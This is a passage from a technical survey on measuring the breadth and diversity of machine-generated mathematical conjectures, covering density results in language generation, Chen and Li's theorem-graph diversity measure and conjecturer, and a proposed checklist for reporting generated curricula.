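*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an algorithm can meet the requirement while covering very little of the language. If the language is the positive whole numbers, an algorithm that outputs only unused powers of 10 is always right and never runs out, but only seven of the first million numbers are powers of 10. Similarly, if the language were all provable theorems, an algorithm that output only 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and so on would meet the requirement.

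To measure breadth, *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the members of the language in a fixed order, for instance by importance. The lower density of an output set is the limit inferior, as n grows, of the share of the first n members that the set contains. The powers of 10 have lower density 0 among the positive integers in their usual order, but 1/2 in an order that puts a power of 10 at every second position. The figure therefore depends on an order that someone has to choose, which is the same problem that arises with the reference set.

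Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has density zero in some cases. Later algorithms guarantee a density of 1/2 in every case. No deterministic algorithm can do better, because the adversary can always reveal the next member in the order before the algorithm outputs it. Cai and colleagues raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, for algorithms that use randomness, provided the adversary doesn't react to their output. They also show that one algorithm can reach these guarantees for any finite number of orders at once, so disagreement about what is important doesn't lower the guarantee. In this model, an algorithm can be correct without being narrow.

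An overall share can hide large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the example of removing every block from 2^k to 2^k + k from the whole numbers. Only 210 of the first million numbers disappear, and the remaining numbers have density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. The paper proves that, for some lists of languages, every algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. For conjectures, it therefore helps to report coverage for each area as well as overall.

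The results depend on the ban on repetition. Strauss and colleagues show that if a fixed share of outputs, however small, may repeat earlier strings, an algorithm can copy everything the adversary reveals and so cover all of it. Coverage, like novelty, is therefore easy to inflate when it is the only requirement.

These theorems apply only partly to conjecturers. The algorithm in the model gets no feedback on whether its output was correct, whereas a proof assistant can check a proof. A program could list all possible proofs in order of length, keep the correct ones and eventually output every provable statement. It would have full density in any order but be useless in practice. Limit theorems don't constrain how much a conjecturer covers in its first million statements, which is the coverage that matters.

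### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li propose a measure that needs no human-written reference. It uses a graph whose nodes are theorems. An edge may join two theorems only if, for every prover of a given type (such as a certain kind of language model), the success rates on the two theorems differ by at most p/2, where p is the minimum success rate for a theorem to count as known.

Their example is a family of statements, each saying that some power of a fixed element g equals a given element h of a finite cyclic group. Multiplying h by g turns one statement into the next, and a prover that can find the exponent for one can find it for the other. Linking each statement to the next arranges the family in a ring. Variants of one template are therefore close together in the graph because of how provers handle them, regardless of their wording.

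Theorems with similar success rates can still differ in content. If every prover of the type nearly always proves two trivial theorems, the condition allows an edge between them even if one concerns sets and the other matrices. Chen and Li let the designer leave out edges but give no rule for choosing which ones.

The prover's knowledge set consists of the theorems it knows. Its τ-step expansion adds every theorem within τ edges of a known one. Chen and Li interpret the added theorems as ones the prover could reach by reducing them, in τ steps of reasoning, to something it can already prove. They measure the diversity of the prover's knowledge by the size of this expansion. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in two clusters has a larger expansion than the one whose theorems all lie in one.

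### When the knowledge set grows exponentially

Their growth theorem concerns a simple form of self-play in which the prover trains on theorems with known proofs and the conjecturer replaces each with a randomly chosen neighbour. The prover's success rate on a neighbour of a theorem it has learned is at least p/2, so repeated attempts will find a proof. The prover then trains on the new theorems, and the process repeats. The theorem assumes that the conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem, and that after each round the prover has learned all but a share δ of the theorems it trained on.

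It also assumes that the graph is infinite and well connected. For every finite set A of theorems, count the neighbours of each member and add up the counts. For a conjecturer that picks neighbours uniformly, there must be a constant κ such that this total is at most κ times the number of edges leaving A. If δ is below 1/(2κ²), the number of known theorems after t rounds is at least a constant times

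((1 − δ) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

If every theorem has three neighbours and the graph has no loops, then κ = 3 works. With δ = 1%, the guaranteed number of known theorems grows by about 10% per round, so it doubles every seven or eight rounds.

Now suppose the theorems are instances of one template, forming an infinite line in which each is linked only to the one before and the one after. The degrees in a block of m consecutive instances sum to 2m, but only two edges leave the block, so the ratio is m. No constant κ works for every m, so the theorem doesn't apply. A conjecturer that takes random steps along such a line spends most of its time revisiting theorems it has already reached.

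Tight clusters cause a similar problem. If 100 theorems are all neighbours of one another and each has one neighbour outside the cluster, the ratio is 100. The theorem then requires δ to be below 0.005% and guarantees growth of at most 0.01% per round. The connectivity assumption therefore excludes much of what makes collapse a problem. Where the assumption holds and no theorem has too many neighbours, Chen and Li note that every finite set of theorems has a large expansion, so size and diversity go together.

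### Measuring diversity across clusters

For graphs with clusters, they define the diversity of a training distribution D. Start from a theorem drawn from D and take τ random steps along the edges. Let D_τ(x) be the chance of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the share of time that a very long walk spends there. Then

Div_τ(D) = 1 / Σ (D_τ(x)² / π(x)).

Take two clusters of three theorems each. The theorems within a cluster are all neighbours, and only a very weak link joins the two clusters. The weights π add up to 1, so each is about 1/6. Let τ be large enough for a walk to mix within its cluster but too small for it to cross the link often.

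If the prover trains on one theorem, the walk ends at each of the three theorems in its cluster with probability about 1/3. The sum is 3 × (1/3)² / (1/6) = 2, so the diversity is about 1/2. Training on all three theorems in the cluster gives the same end distribution, so the diversity is still about 1/2. If the prover trains evenly on both clusters, the walk ends at each of the six theorems with probability 1/6. The sum is then 6 × (1/6)² / (1/6) = 1, so the diversity is 1.

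| The prover trains on | No steps (τ = 0) | After mixing within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| one theorem | 1/6 | about 1/2 |
| all three theorems of one cluster | 1/2 | about 1/2 |
| one theorem from each cluster | 1/3 | about 1 |
| all six theorems | 1 | 1 |

Without any mixing steps, three theorems from one cluster appear more diverse than two from different clusters. Mixing reverses the order. By this measure, a thousand variants in one cluster count for no more than one, a property the text-based scores lack. The measure still depends on how evenly the data is split between clusters. If 90% of the training data comes from one of two clusters and 10% from the other, the diversity is about 0.61, which is the Hill number with squared shares, 1/(0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22, divided by the number of clusters.

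Chen and Li prove that a high diversity guarantees a large expansion. If the prover has learned a share q of its training distribution, its τ-step expansion contains at least q² · Div_τ(D) / (largest π) theorems. With q = 1, this lower bound is about three theorems for training on one cluster and six for training on both. The number of steps τ has to suit the clusters. With too few steps, near neighbours still count as different, and with too many, the walk's end point hardly depends on its starting point, so every training set scores close to 1.

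### A conjecturer that leaves its cluster

The proposed conjecturer uses the same idea to decide where to go next. The diffusion similarity of two theorems y and y′ compares where τ-step walks from them end:

φ(y, y′) = Σ p_τ(y, z) · p_τ(y′, z) / π(z),

where p_τ(y, z) is the chance that a walk from y ends at z and the sum runs over all theorems z. In the example, it is about 2 for theorems in the same cluster and about 0 for theorems in different ones.

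To maximise the diversity of its next step, the conjecturer assigns probabilities to the current theorem's neighbours so that two independent choices have the lowest possible average diffusion similarity. In the earlier example of a theorem with 99 neighbours in its own cluster and one outside, a uniform choice leaves the cluster 1% of the time. The new rule treats the 99 as nearly one option, so the conjecturer leaves about half the time.

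Chen and Li prove an upper bound on how long the new conjecturer takes to spread over the whole graph, for a special family of graphs in which clusters of M theorems each link to r other clusters. The bound is smaller than the one for uniform choices by a factor of about M/r². They haven't proved that uniform choices take as long as their bound allows, although they believe both bounds are tight.

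Computing the diffusion similarity directly requires exploring the graph around each theorem. Their alternative is to train an embedding model to give a large inner product to two theorems that random walks reach from a common starting point, and a small one to two unrelated theorems. If the model can represent the ideal solution and training finds it, the inner product equals the diffusion similarity.

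Chen and Li present the framework as pure theory, and it has not yet been tested on a prover. The list of neighbours is the hardest part to supply, because each edge must hold for every prover of a type. One could approximate the list by comparing pass rates across several saved versions of a prover, but a pass rate near 50% measured over eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Trained conjecturers also may not fit the assumptions. The random walk must use the same weight in both directions between two neighbours, whereas STP trains its conjecturer to move from easier statements to harder ones. Chen and Li also acknowledge that their conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover and cannot combine two theorems into a third.

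### What to report for a generated curriculum

None of these measures is enough alone, but a small set would let readers compare one generated curriculum with another:

1. **The sample.** The number of conjectures, the saved version of the model and the prompts that produced them, and the share with accepted proofs.
2. **Templates.** The exact rule for when two conjectures share a template, the number of templates, exp(H), and its ratio to the starting model's value. Repeating the calculation with a second, looser or stricter rule shows how much depends on that choice.
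3. **Unseen templates.** The Good–Turing estimate under the same rules.
4. **Coverage.** Results for at least two named reference sets that the prompts did not contain, at several limits, with a separate figure for each area. Coverage by an equal number of human-written statements provides a standard of comparison. If 10,000 theorems from one part of Mathlib cover only 70% of another part, a conjecturer with 65% is doing well.
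5. **Held-out topics.** The pass rate and the number of statements solved in areas that the designer kept out of the prompts, the targets and the training data. This extends the earlier test on held-out templates to whole subjects and needs the same kind of control.

The last item takes the most work, but it is the only one that tests whether the variety helped the prover. The coding experiments in *CompassPlay* show how results inside and outside the training topics can diverge. One model both wrote and solved programming tasks, and the tests also included mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy late in training:

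| Reward for writing tasks | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward improved coding by about two points and left mathematics roughly unchanged. Testing only coding would have shown steady progress. The version without a reward had a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. Mathematics was also not fully held out for the third method, because that method's reward compared each coding task with 32 mathematics problems. A strict test would also keep the held-out topics out of the reward.
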